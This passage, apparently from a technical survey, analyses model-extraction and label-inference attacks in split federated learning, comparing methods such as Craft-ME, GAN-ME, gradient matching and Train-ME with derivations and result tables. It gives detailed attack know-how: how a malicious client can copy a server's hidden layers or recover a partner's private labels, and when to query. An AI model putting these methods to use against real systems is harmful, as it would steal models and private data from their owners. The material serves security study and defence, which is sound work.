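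Using CIFAR-100 as auxiliary data favors the attacker because it closely resembles CIFAR-10. The two datasets have no classes in common, but both come from the same large collection of small web photographs, and their images have the same size and much the same style. A hospital attacking a model trained on other hospitals' scans might have auxiliary data this similar, but someone who joined only to steal the model might not.

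### How much the architecture matters

The attack also needs the right architecture. At $N=5$ and with 10,000 queries, Li, Rakin and colleagues' surrogate reached 65.77% accuracy when its architecture matched the server-side part, but only 11% to 18% when they altered the architecture slightly. Reducing the queries from 100,000 to 10,000 had a smaller effect, lowering the matching surrogate's accuracy by about 15 points, from 80.28% to 65.77%.

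Milli and colleagues had found that a mismatch between the surrogate's and target's architectures did less harm. When a two-layer network copied a one-layer MNIST classifier, gradients cut the number of queries a hundredfold, and when a one-layer network copied a two-layer one, they initially cut it tenfold. But the attacker also saw the target's predictions, and a surrogate with the wrong architecture can still learn from those.

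Matching gradients is a stricter requirement on the surrogate than matching outputs, because a ReLU network is made of flat pieces. Two networks with different architectures can have nearly the same outputs even though their pieces meet in different places and slope in different directions. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) proves that for any finite set of points, some ReLU network has exactly the required outputs and gradients at those points. The result doesn't establish how large the network must be, so it doesn't help an attacker whose surrogate has a fixed size. It also doesn't cover how the network behaves between the points, where the test images lie.

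An attacker who is unsure of the target's architecture could train several candidate surrogates on some of the stored gradients and keep the one that best predicts the rest. This takes computing time but no further queries. The slightly altered surrogates did so badly that this method would work only if one candidate's architecture almost exactly matched the target's. It therefore suits targets with a standard design.

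### Too little information, or too hard a search?

The failure at $N=8$ could mean that 100,000 gradients contain too little information about eight layers, or that they contain enough but the training procedure can't find the weights.

The latter explanation seems more likely, though the argument for it is indirect. Under the conditions given earlier, an attacker who sends each of 10,000 images under all ten labels can calculate the frozen target's predictions for all of them. Milli and colleagues copied an entire VGG-11 to 75% accuracy from predictions alone, using at most 10,000 images. Their images came from CIFAR-10 itself, which made the task easier, but their attacker also had to learn the first layers. A surrogate's accuracy of 12.45% is so far below 75% that a lack of information seems unlikely to explain it.

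The one-weight model shows how the search can fail. With both labels, the loss is

$$(w^2-w-2)^2 + (w^2-4)^2 .$$

It is zero only at the true weight, $w=2$, so the attacker has all the information it needs. But the loss also has a false minimum near $w=-1.43$. An attacker who starts from a negative weight and takes small downhill steps will end up there, with a loss of about 6. If the attacker could see the target's output, it could minimise $(w-2)^2$ instead, which has a single minimum. (For deep networks, matching outputs has false minima too, so the example shows only that matching gradients can add to them.)

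ReLU creates another difficulty. Suppose a unit in the target computes $\max(a-1,0)$, while the surrogate's version computes $\max(a-b,0)$ and starts at $b=3$. At $a=2$ and $a=4$, the target's slopes are both 1, and the surrogate's are 0 and 1. A small change in $b$ changes neither of the surrogate's slopes, so comparing slopes alone doesn't show which way to move $b$. Comparing outputs does, because at $a=4$ the target's output is 3 and the surrogate's is 1, and lowering $b$ closes the gap. GM-ME avoids part of this problem, because the gradient of the loss also depends on the predicted probabilities, which change smoothly with $b$. But its gradient-matching loss still jumps whenever a surrogate unit switches on or off at one of the stored activations, and gradient descent follows the local slope, which doesn't reflect these jumps.

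The squared differences also give large gradients most of the weight. In the earlier two-class example, where one gradient is 999 times as long as the other, the same percentage error counts about a million times as much in the longer one. The surrogate may therefore learn little from the shorter gradient, and so little about how confident the target is.

Any of these could make the search hard, but the published accuracies don't show which, if any, caused the failure. An attacker could narrow down the cause by checking the final loss. If the surrogate cannot reproduce even the gradients it trained on, the search probably failed. If it reproduces them but still misclassifies the test images, there were too few queries or the query images were unsuitable.

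Research outside security has mostly found that derivatives help, but always in combination with outputs, a practice called Sobolev training. Czarnecki and colleagues tried it on seven functions used to test optimisation methods, and it reduced the error on six of them, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, a surface covered in small bumps, when the network had few training points. The slope on the side of a bump is a poor guide to the surface a short distance away. If the server-side part becomes similarly bumpy as it gets deeper, the attacker would need many more auxiliary images, but none of these experiments measured that.

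*Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the combined loss is highly nonconvex even for shallow networks, so success isn't guaranteed. Its analysis covers two-layer ReLU networks and assumes that the outputs are available. The method can also work at a larger scale. *DeepLight* (2026) trained an image-to-image network that simulates how light travels through tissue, and matched the derivatives in just one sampled direction per training image. This improved both the derivatives and the network's performance on new cases. A client's query gives similar information, since the gradient for one label is the table of score gradients combined in one direction. However, the client doesn't get the output that normally comes with it.

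### Matching gradients to recover labels

In other forms of split learning, attackers have used gradient matching to steal labels. In *ExPLoit*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2023) consider two companies that hold different halves of the same data. For instance, an advertising company knows who clicked on an advertisement, and a shop knows who then bought something. The advertising company runs the first layers on its inputs. The shop runs the remaining layers, computes the loss with its private labels and returns the gradient.

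Here the attacker is the company with the inputs. Unlike a client running GM-ME, it cannot choose the labels, because the other side supplies them and keeps them secret. It records the activation $z$ and the gradient for each input, and afterwards replays the training with a surrogate model and a surrogate label $y'$ for every input, both of which it adjusts. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert \nabla_z \mathcal L' - \nabla_z\mathcal L\rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_{ce}\,\frac{\mathbb E\,[H(y',p')]}{H(P_y)} \;+\; \lambda_p\, D_{KL}(P_y \,\Vert\, P_{y'}) .$$

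The gradient term compares the replayed gradients with the real ones. The term with $\lambda_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's prediction $p'$ and the surrogate label. Minimising it pushes each label towards a single class and brings the surrogate's prediction into agreement with the label. The term with $\lambda_p$ keeps the class proportions close to their known values $P_y$, so the attacker has to know roughly how common each class is. This information is often public, for example for diseases or online purchases.

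After ten epochs of training, the attack recovered 99.53% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 94.38% on CIFAR-100 and 80.61% on Tiny-ImageNet when the hidden side had two fully connected layers. Label recovery on CIFAR-100 dropped to 65.74% when the hidden side also had convolutional layers. The surrogate always had three fully connected layers, so its architecture never matched the hidden side's in the image experiments, but the attack still worked far better than GM-ME did with a slightly altered surrogate.

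Recovering labels is easier than stealing the model, because a label is one of a small number of options and inputs with the same label tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. A surrogate that sorts the gradients into the right groups can recover the labels even if it is a poor copy of the hidden layers. Kariyappa and Qureshi scored the recovered labels and not the surrogate, so their accuracies don't show that the attacker could have stolen the model.

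Their experiments do offer evidence on how hard gradient matching is to optimise. UnSplit, another attack of this kind, uses only the gradient term. When Kariyappa and Qureshi ran it on CIFAR-10, it recovered 10.99% of the labels, about as many as guessing. They credit their own success to the two additional terms, which in their view keep the search out of poor local minima. On some datasets the terms clearly matter:

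| Dataset | Labels recovered with all three terms | With the gradient term only |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.84% | 27.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.96% | 99.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.38% | 20.38% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.61% | 8.88% |

But on CIFAR-10 the gradient term was enough on its own, so the missing terms can't explain UnSplit's failure there. UnSplit ran its search once, for 50 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001, while ExPLoit tried 500 combinations of settings, with learning rates for the labels 10 to 100 times as high, and kept the result whose gradients matched best. Nearly the same objective thus gave 11% or almost 100%, depending on how the attacker ran the optimisation. That is a good reason not to treat GM-ME's 12.45% at $N=8$ as a limit on what an attacker can learn from gradients.

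Later label attacks make the search easier by adding assumptions. *Label Inference Attack against Split Learning under Regression Setting* (2023) extends the approach to numeric labels, such as prices, and assumes that the attack happens late in training, when the hidden model already fits its data well. Kariyappa and Qureshi's results support attacking late, since their attack recovered only 30.65% of CIFAR-100 labels after the first epoch.

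In the language-model attack that Miao and colleagues study, the server is the attacker, and the client keeps the text and the model's first and last layers. The server knows the pretrained weights from which the client started fine-tuning, so it uses these in place of the client's last layers, holds them fixed and searches only for the text. Similarly, a client attacking a server that is fine-tuning a public model could start the surrogate from the public weights instead of random ones, so the search would begin much closer to the target.

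## Do other uses of gradients beat simply training on some data?

Li, Rakin and colleagues describe five attacks, one of which is gradient matching. The other four train the surrogate in the ordinary way, on labelled images. Craft-ME and GAN-ME use gradients to create images for an attacker who has none. Train-ME uses a small number of real training images and no gradients. SoftTrain-ME also starts with a small number of real images, but uses gradients to add detail to their labels.

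### Manufacturing images from noise

A client can't ask the server what an image shows, but it can pick a label and search for an image that fits it. Craft-ME does this one image at a time:

1. The attacker picks a label $c$, say "cat", and starts from an image $x$ of random noise.
2. It runs $x$ through the client-side part, sends the activation to the server with the label "cat", and receives the gradient.
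3. It continues the backward pass through its own layers, which gives the gradient with respect to the image, and changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: $x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla_x \mathcal L$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss is small, and stores the image with its label.
5. Once it has enough images, it trains the surrogate to assign them their labels.

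A small loss means the target classifies the image as a cat with high confidence. The server never returns the loss, but the attacker can estimate when to stop because the gradient $J^\top(p-e_c)$ shrinks towards zero as the probability of the chosen label approaches 1. Each step uses one query, so if each image took 50 steps, 100,000 queries would produce 2,000 images.

An attacker would learn much less from noise it had not adjusted. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that a random input to a CIFAR-10 classifier has a one in ten million chance of resembling the training data. Craft-ME finds inputs that the target classifies confidently, but it does nothing to make them look like photographs.

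Shafran and colleagues show why this matters with a simple classifier. Its boundary between two classes is a straight line across the region where real data lie, so two points are enough to find it. They then add bends to the boundary outside that region. An attacker who doesn't know where the real data lie must learn the bends too, which takes at least ten points in their most complicated version, even though the part worth stealing hasn't changed. Similarly, a surrogate trained on crafted images could match the target's outputs on strange patterns but not on photos of cats.

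GAN-ME replaces the individual images with a generator, a network that turns a random vector $z$ and a label $c$ into an image $G(z|c)$. The attacker sends the image's activation to the server as before, but backpropagates the gradient through the image to the generator's weights. Each query therefore improves the images the generator produces later. After training the generator, the attacker can produce any number of labelled images without further queries.

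GAN-ME is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator competes with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. GAN-ME's generator instead minimises the target's loss, with no competing network. An easy way to do that is to output the same low-loss image for a class whatever $z$ is. Li, Rakin and colleagues ran into this problem, known as mode collapse, and added a loss term that encourages varied outputs. Once fully trained, the generator produced plenty of images with a small loss for every label, though they didn't look natural.

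### Training on real images

In Train-ME, the attacker takes the client-side part, adds new layers in place of the server's, and trains the result on its own images and their true labels. The attacker sends the server only what an honest client would send, so there are no suspicious queries to detect.

The table compares all five attacks on a VGG-11 with 91.89% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and weights that barely change. Craft-ME, GAN-ME and gradient matching (GM-ME) had 100,000 gradient queries. Train-ME and SoftTrain-ME had 1,000 randomly chosen training images, 2% of the full set. The baseline is a whole network trained on 1,000 images without using the client-side part.

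| Attack | Real training images | Gradients | Accuracy, $N=2$ | Accuracy, $N=5$ | Accuracy, $N=8$ | Fidelity, $N=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | none | yes | 91.64% | 83.46% | 35.48% | 86.32% |
| GAN-ME | none | yes | 91.86% | 84.93% | 18.82% | 87.49% |
| GM-ME | none (auxiliary data) | yes | 92.02% | 80.28% | 12.45% | 84.33% |
| Train-ME | 1,000 | no | 92.05% | 90.82% | 70.28% | 94.84% |
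| SoftTrain-ME | 1,000 | yes | 91.99% | 90.48% | 71.32% | 94.67% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | no | 49.64% | 49.64% | 49.64% | 50.62% |

With two layers on the server, every attack succeeds. At $N=5$, Train-ME is about six points ahead of the best attack that uses no real images. At $N=8$, Train-ME is twice as accurate as Craft-ME, and even the baseline, which uses nothing from the target, beats all three attacks that rely on 100,000 gradient queries.

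The baseline and Train-ME used the same number of real images, but only Train-ME used the client-side part of the model. At $N=5$, using that part raised the surrogate's accuracy by 41 points, to within about one point of the target's. Adding gradients then lowered it by a third of a point. At $N=8$, where the client holds only three layers, using those layers raised accuracy by 21 points, and adding gradients raised it by one more. So on CIFAR-10, almost all of the improvement for an attacker with 1,000 real images comes from the layers that split federated learning gives to every client.

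Those layers are useful to the attacker because the owner has already trained them. At $N=5$ the client holds six convolutional layers whose weights reflect the whole training set, not just the attacker's 2% of it. If their output already separates cats from trucks reasonably well, the attacker needs few examples to train the remaining layers.

Shafran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary extraction, where the attacker sees predictions. They found that access to data like the target's training data matters more than how cleverly the attacker chooses its queries. An attacker with such data mainly uses the target to label its images, and there may be cheaper ways to label them. They estimated that labelling CIFAR-10 commercially would cost $2,000 to $2,400. At the higher price, an attack with 20 million synthetic queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012,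 while an attack with 3,000 real images saves money if each label costs less than $0.80.

They add that someone who already has labelled data often has no need to steal a model. That doesn't hold in split federated learning, where clients need labelled data to take part honestly. Training on 1,000 labelled images alone produced a poor classifier, but combining the same images with the client-side part of the model produced a nearly perfect copy.

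### Does SoftTrain-ME use gradients well?

The finding that gradients add almost nothing to real images depends on SoftTrain-ME using the gradients well, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

The obvious alternative is to train on the real labels and match the target's gradients at the same time. Li, Rakin and colleagues tried this and found that the two goals conflicted. The loss term for the real labels usually dominated, and the gradient-matching term even made the surrogate worse. They turned to soft labels, which assign most of the probability to the correct class and spread the rest over the others. Unlike an ordinary label, a soft label can record that a photograph of a cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

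They took the method from Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, who used it to improve a network's own training. For each image, Gu and colleagues compute one explanation map per class, showing which parts of the image count towards that class. The correct class $c$ gets a fixed weight $\alpha$, which they set to 0.9. Each wrong class $k$ gets more of the remainder the more its map $e_k$ resembles the map $e_c$ for the correct class:

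$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\cos(e_k,e_c)+1}{\sum_{m\neq c}\big(\cos(e_m,e_c)+1\big)}.$$

The cosine is 1 if two maps point in the same direction and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions, so adding 1 ensures that no weight is negative. The weights for all classes add up to 1.

SoftTrain-ME uses the gradient that the server returns for label $k$ in place of the map $e_k$, so it needs one query per class for every image. The formula printed by Li, Rakin and colleagues also omits the $+1$ from the numerator but keeps it in the denominator. For two wrong classes with cosines of 0.5 and $-0.5$, the original formula gives weights of 0.075 and 0.025, but the printed one gives 0.025 and $-0.025$, and a probability can't be negative. The omission is probably a misprint, and the experiments may have used the correct version.

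Restoring the $+1$ leaves a more serious problem, which neither paper discusses. The explanation maps describe each class separately, whereas the server's gradients are tied together by the identity derived earlier, $\sum_k p_k g_k = 0$. Rearranging it gives

$$g_c = -\frac{1}{p_c}\sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,g_k .$$

The gradient for the correct label therefore points away from a weighted average of the gradients for the wrong labels, with the largest weights on the wrong classes to which the target gives the highest probability. So a likely wrong class can get a lower cosine, and a smaller share of the soft label, than an unlikely one.

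Suppose the target gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck, and the gradients of the three class scores have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. The gradient for "cat" then has a cosine of about $-0.99$ with the gradient for "dog" and $-0.51$ with the gradient for "truck". Even with the correct formula, the soft label gives 0.001 to dog and 0.099 to truck, reversing their order. In a real network the score gradients are not at right angles, so the order won't always reverse, but nothing in the method prevents this.

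The attacker could get more informative soft labels than the cosines from the same gradients, because, as shown earlier, the gradients for all ten labels usually determine a frozen target's exact probabilities. This could hardly help at $N=5$, where Train-ME is already within about a point of the target, but it might help substantially at $N=8$, where the gap is more than 21 points.

Experiments with soft labels on full training sets suggest a modest gain. Gu and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 using a larger network's predicted probabilities, which raised their accuracy from 86.86% to 88.48% and from 85.18% to 86.55%. An attacker with only 1,000 images might gain more, since it has more to learn from each image.

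Li, Rakin and colleagues found SoftTrain-ME slightly better than Train-ME when the server held six or more layers, though only by about one point at $N=8$. Even that lead may not come from the gradients. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues shuffled the larger network's probabilities among the wrong classes, which destroyed the information about similarity. The small networks still reached 87.73% and 86.30%, keeping more than half of the improvement. Gu and colleagues explain that giving some probability to wrong classes keeps a network from becoming overconfident, whichever classes receive it. An attacker can get this benefit without any queries by spreading 10% of the probability evenly over the wrong classes, a standard technique called label smoothing. Comparing SoftTrain-ME with label smoothing at $N=8$ would show how much the server's gradients contribute.

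### Fewer queries and fewer images

Li, Rakin and colleagues also tested the attacks that use no real training images with 10,000 and 1,000 queries instead of 100,000. All three attacks became much worse when the server held many layers. With fewer than four layers on the server, Craft-ME and GM-ME still succeeded, but GAN-ME mostly did not.

Craft-ME performed best with a small query budget, probably because it completes images one at a time, so an attacker who runs out of queries halfway still has half the images. With GAN-ME, the attacker must first train a generator, and a half-trained generator may produce no useful images. With a large query budget, GAN-ME outperformed Craft-ME for $N$ up to 5.

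Train-ME can also work with far fewer than 1,000 images. Li, Chen and colleagues tested it with five layers on the server, against a target trained from scratch to 90.5% accuracy. The surrogate reached 71.71% accuracy with 50 images, 80.78% with 100 and 83.35% with 200. Their own attack, which does use gradients, was 12 points more accurate with 50 images but only 2.5 points more accurate with 200. Part of this advantage came from starting to train the surrogate earlier, which doesn't require gradients. The trend supports the view that gradients mainly help attackers who have few or no real images.

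Such attackers may now have a simpler option. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained surrogates in 180 configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. In some configurations, the attacker had no real data and used images generated by Stable Diffusion. These attacks used at most 45,000 queries, fewer than the number of images in the target's training set, and matched earlier attacks without real data that had used about a hundred times as many queries.

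Their attacker relied on the target to label the images, which a server in split federated learning can refuse to do. But a client that asks an image generator for a picture of a cat already has a plausible label. It could run Train-ME on generated pictures and skip the gradient queries. Neither study of split federated learning tried this, but realistic pictures seem a better substitute for training data than the unnatural images that GAN-ME produces. This attack would work less well for specialised data, such as medical scans, that a general image generator can't imitate.

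### Harder tasks and other networks

Train-ME works better on some datasets than others. Li, Rakin and colleagues repeated it with 1,000 images and $N=5$ on other datasets. The surrogate came very close to the target on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but was more than 20 points behind on CIFAR-100. One reason may be that 1,000 images provide 100 examples per class in CIFAR-10, but only 10 per class in CIFAR-100.

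They also attacked a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with about 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes. The attacker had 2% or 20% of the training images, and the surrogate fell about 10 points short even with only two layers on the server. Because 2% of ImageNet is more than 25,000 images, an attacker may need a lot of data even when it needs only a small share.

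Oliynyk and colleagues argue that task complexity affects extraction more than the target model's complexity does. The results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet fit this view, but the target's architecture also matters. On CIFAR-10, Train-ME was much less effective against ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, than against VGG-11 with the same nominal $N=5$.

Part of that difference comes from how Li, Rakin and colleagues count layers. They count each ResNet block as one layer, but a standard block in ResNet-20 contains two convolutional layers. Four blocks and the final layer therefore make nine layers of weights for the attacker to replace, compared with five in VGG-11. An owner who compares architectures by $N$ alone could misjudge how much of each model is hidden.

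MobileNetV2 seems to fall between VGG-11 and ResNet-32 in its resistance to copying. Li, Rakin and colleagues found it much easier to copy than ResNet-32 when the server held a similar share of the layers, but they still list it in their summary with ResNet-20 as more resistant than VGG-11.

Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection against Train-ME. When the attacker used a surrogate that was longer, shorter, wider or thinner than the real server-side part, every attack except GM-ME performed about as well as it did with a matching architecture. Train-ME only needs layers that can learn the task from the client-side part's output, and many architectures can do that.

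### What an attacker can do with the copy

A copy with 90.82% accuracy is nearly as useful as the original to someone who only wants a working classifier. An attacker doing reconnaissance can also use the copy to compute adversarial examples, slightly altered images that may fool the target too.

Li, Rakin and colleagues tested adversarial images made with surrogates from Train-ME, and report that the target resists them better if the owner chooses a suitable $N$. This is consistent with the surrogate's fidelity, which falls from 99.29% at $N=2$ to 94.84% at $N=5$ and 71.79% at $N=8$. But the attacker has an advantage at any $N$, because the surrogate starts with the target's own first layers. As long as the attacker leaves those layers unchanged, altering an image changes their output identically in both models, and only the later layers can respond differently.

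The surrogate also shares many of the target's mistakes. At $N=5$, its fidelity is 4.02 points higher than its accuracy. That difference equals the share of images on which both models give the same wrong label, minus the share on which only the surrogate is right. Both groups lie within the 8.11% of images that the target gets wrong, so the shared mistakes must make up between 4.02% and 6.07% of all test images. The surrogate therefore repeats between half and three quarters of the target's mistakes, although the attacker never queried the target about any image. For the baseline, which lacks the client-side part, the same calculation gives between 12% and 56%. (These ranges are approximate, since the published accuracy and fidelity are each the best value reached and may come from different moments in training.)

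The surrogate agrees with the target on at least 96% of the images that the target classifies correctly. Oliynyk and colleagues found the same imbalance in their own experiments, with surrogates copying the target's correct labels much better than its mistakes. They conclude that an accurate target is easier to copy with high fidelity, because it makes fewer of the mistakes that a surrogate tends not to copy.

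While training continues, a client doesn't need a copy of the model to make adversarial examples. It can submit a real photograph with its true label and follow the gradient in the direction that raises the loss, which is Craft-ME's procedure with the sign reversed. A copy becomes useful for this once training ends and the server stops returning gradients.

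## Why are only recent gradients useful?

A gradient describes the target's weights at the moment the server computed it. If the weights never change, an attacker can collect gradients indefinitely and use them all. But the attacker wants a copy of the finished model, and if the server is training that model from scratch, a gradient from an early epoch describes weights that the server has long since replaced.

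Both studies of split federated learning sent the same input in different epochs to see how much the gradient changed. Li, Rakin and colleagues found that it differed drastically between epochs. Li, Chen and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation of the gradient's values, and both shifted a great deal over 200 epochs. These statistics are a crude test because gradients that point in different directions can share them, but a large shift in either one shows that the gradient changed.

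### How wrong an old gradient can be

Let $w_t$ be the server-side weights after training step $t$, and let $T$ be the last step. For a given activation and label, the attacker has stored the gradient $g^{(t)}$ but would like to have $g^{(T)}$. The error is limited by how far the weights moved in between:

$$\lVert g^{(t)} - g^{(T)}\rVert \;\le\; \beta\,\lVert w_t - w_T\rVert \;\le\; \beta \sum_{s=t}^{T-1} \eta_s \lVert u_s\rVert .$$

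The constant $\beta$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights change. In each step $s$, the server moves the weights by a learning rate $\eta_s$ times an update $u_s$, so they end up no further from where they started than the total length of these moves. The bound follows from elementary calculus and appears in neither study.

In the one-weight model from earlier, the gradient is $w(wa-y)$. Suppose the attacker sends $a=1$ with the label $y=0$ when the weight is 1.5, and training later raises the weight to 2. The stored gradient is 2.25, but the final model would have returned 4, so the error is 1.75. The gradient changes at a rate of $2w$, which is at most 4 in this range, and the weight moved by 0.5, so by the bound the error can be at most $4 \times 0.5 = 2$.

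If the attacker also has a fresh gradient of 4 and fits one surrogate weight to both, the best fit is $w=\sqrt{3.125}\approx 1.77$, which matches neither the target's old weight nor its current one. With nine old gradients for every fresh one, the best fit drops to about 1.56, so collecting more old gradients makes the copy worse.

The learning rate largely determines how quickly gradients go out of date. Li, Rakin and colleagues started training at a rate of 0.05 and multiplied it by 0.2 three times, so the final rate was 1/125 of the first. The last column of the table gives the sum of the learning rates over all remaining epochs, which is the part of the bound that depends on the schedule.

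| Epochs | Learning rate | Sum of rates from the start of this phase to the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 0.05 | 3.696 |
| 61–120 | 0.01 | 0.696 |
| 121–160 | 0.002 | 0.096 |
| 161–200 | 0.0004 | 0.016 |

If the updates stayed the same size before being scaled by the learning rate, a gradient collected just after epoch 120 could be six times as wrong as one collected just after epoch 160, and a gradient from the start of training could be 231 times as wrong. A single epoch at the initial learning rate can move the weights three times as far as the last forty epochs together.

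The bound can be loose late in training, because the weights often jitter back and forth and end up close to where they were. It is also too optimistic for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump when a unit switches on or off. No finite $\beta$ therefore holds exactly for these networks, and even a small movement of the weights can change some gradients abruptly.

The clients' layers also change during training. An attacker who stores each activation with its gradient still has a correct record of how the server's layers responded to that activation. But by the end of training, the clients' layers turn the same image into a different activation, so the record may describe activations that the finished model no longer produces.

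### Gradients also change size

Cross-entropy adds another complication, because the size of its gradients depends on how confident the target is. In the earlier two-class example, the target gave class 1 a probability of 0.8, and the gradients for labels 1 and 2 had lengths 1 and 4. If further training raises that probability to 0.98 and changes nothing else, the gradient for label 1 shrinks to a length of 0.1 and the gradient for label 2 grows to 4.9.

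The target's decision about this input and the directions of both gradients are the same as before. An attacker who matches gradients number by number would still train the surrogate to be both 80% and 98% confident about the same input. Rescaling all gradients to the same length would remove this conflict, but also the information about how confident the target is.

### A toy example of how many gradients to keep

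An attacker who keeps only the newest gradients has very few of them, but keeping more means including older ones. The following toy example, which is not from either study, shows this tradeoff.

Suppose the attacker wants to know a single weight that drifts upwards by $d$ in every training step. Each gradient gives an estimate of the weight at that step, with a random error of standard deviation $s$. The attacker averages the last $k$ estimates. Their average age is $(k-1)/2$ steps, so the result lags behind the current weight by $(k-1)d/2$, while the random errors partly cancel and leave a variance of $s^2/k$. The mean squared error is

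$$E(k) = \left(\frac{(k-1)\,d}{2}\right)^{2} + \frac{s^2}{k}.$$

With $s=0.1$, the typical error (the square root of $E$) is as follows.

| Gradients kept | Fast drift, $d=0.01$ | Slow drift, $d=0.002$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 6 | **0.048** | 0.041 |
| 17 | 0.084 | **0.029** |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.100 |

Averaging the last 6 gradients works best when the weight drifts quickly, and averaging the last 17 works best when it drifts slowly. Under fast drift, an attacker who averages the last 100 gradients does five times worse than one who uses only the latest. Averaging reduces random errors, but old gradients share a bias because they lag behind the current weight, and adding more gradients of the same age doesn't remove it.

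Setting the derivative of $E$ to zero gives a best $k$ of roughly $(2s^2/d^2)^{1/3}$. If the updates kept their size, each reduction of the learning rate would cut the drift by a factor of five, which would let the attacker use about three times as many gradients. Cutting the drift by a factor of 125 would allow 25 times as many.

The formula also implies that an attacker who can make ten times as many queries in every step should keep gradients from fewer steps. The variance of each step's estimate falls to a tenth. With random error this small, lag limits the attacker, so with fast drift the best $k$ drops from 6 to 3.

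If the attacker knew that the drift was steady, it could fit a straight line through the last 100 estimates and use the line's final value as its current estimate. The typical error would be about 0.02, lower than for any average in the table. Weights do not move in straight lines during real training, so this method would probably fail over long periods, though it might extend the usable window somewhat.

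### What happened when the target trained from scratch

Li, Rakin and colleagues trained VGG-11 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the 50,000 training images among ten honest clients. For the attacks that need no real training images, the attacker joined as an additional client and began sending malicious queries at epoch 160. They chose this late start because the model is by then accurate enough to be worth stealing, and the low learning rate keeps its gradients steadier.

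Every client sends the same number of examples per epoch, so the attacker made about 200,000 queries by the end. That was twice as many as in the fine-tuning experiments, but the surrogates were much worse.

| Attack | $N=2$, fine-tuning | $N=2$, from scratch | $N=5$, fine-tuning | $N=5$, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91.64% | 85.99% | 83.46% | 35.58% |
| GAN-ME | 91.86% | 85.99% | 84.93% | 40.03% |
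| GM-ME | 92.02% | 53.06% | 80.28% | 12.13% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 91.99% | 90.31% | 90.48% | 87.02% |
| Train-ME | 92.05% | 90.58% | 90.82% | 89.86% |

Train-ME uses no gradients, and its accuracy hardly drops. It also had more data in the new experiment, because the attacker held a client's normal share of 5,000 images instead of 1,000. With those images alone and no access to the client-side part of the model, an attacker reached 72.63% accuracy. That is more than 30 points higher than any of the three attacks without real images at $N=5$, and higher than GM-ME even at $N=2$.

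In Li, Rakin and colleagues' table, the best result at $N=5$ for an attack without training data is 40.03% accuracy. They write in their discussion that such attacks still succeed at $N=5$, with around 86% accuracy, but that is the table's figure for $N=2$. The table is almost certainly right, because Li, Chen and colleagues later measured 45.45% for GAN-ME with five layers on the server, in a system with five clients, and they describe the earlier attacks as losing more than 40 points when the target trains from scratch.

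Li, Rakin and colleagues got better surrogates with each of Craft-ME, GAN-ME and GM-ME when they launched the attack at epoch 160 rather than epoch 120, even though the earlier start collects twice as many gradients.

Gradient matching was by far the most sensitive to the age of the gradients. It reached meaningful accuracy only when the attacker discarded all but the gradients from the last 10 training steps, and a window of 50 steps was too long. If each batch held 128 images, a common size, 10 steps would supply 1,280 gradients, or less than 1% of those the attacker had collected.

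Having so few gradients must make extraction harder, but it doesn't explain the whole failure. In the fine-tuning experiments, GM-ME still succeeded with 1,000 queries when the server held fewer than four layers. With a similar number of recent gradients from a model in training, it reached only 53.06% at $N=2$.

### Why a generator copes better than stored gradients

Each attack keeps something different from its queries, and this affects how badly old gradients hurt it.

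GM-ME stores the gradients themselves. Each contains thousands of numbers, and the surrogate has to reproduce all of them. When the target changes, nearly all the numbers become slightly wrong, and the attacker can correct them only by sending the query again.

Craft-ME keeps images with their labels. A label is much coarser than a gradient, and it remains correct until the target's prediction for the image changes. But crafted images start as noise, and the attacker adjusts them to suit the target's current weights. Li, Rakin and colleagues explain that an image with a small loss at one epoch can have a large loss in the final model.

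GAN-ME keeps only the generator. Each new gradient adjusts the generator's weights to suit the current target, so recent queries gradually overwrite the effect of older ones. When training ends, the attacker produces a new set of images from a generator that has followed the target up to the last step.

Results on CIFAR-100 and MobileNetV2 support part of this account. Each cell gives the surrogate's accuracy in the fine-tuning case and then its accuracy when the target trained from scratch.

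| Attack | CIFAR-100, VGG-11, $N=2$ | CIFAR-100, VGG-11, $N=5$ | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, $N=2$ | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, $N=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 66.44% → 11.53% | 15.40% → 2.41% | 92.29% → 78.55% | 61.08% → 58.76% |
| GAN-ME | 56.54% → 49.40% | 6.69% → 10.75% | 92.67% → 77.08% | 57.61% → 32.49% |
| GM-ME | 68.76% → 4.05% | 1.28% → 1.23% | 93.20% → 31.23% | 91.86% → 17.81% |

On CIFAR-100 with two layers on the server, gradient matching goes from the best attack when the target is fixed to the worst when it is still being trained, while GAN-ME loses only seven points. With MobileNetV2 at $N=5$, gradient matching falls from 91.86% to 17.81%. The architecture and the number of hidden layers are the same in both conditions, and gradient matching could find the right weights when the target was fixed. Therefore, neither the size of the server-side part nor the difficulty of the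 search can explain this failure on its own.

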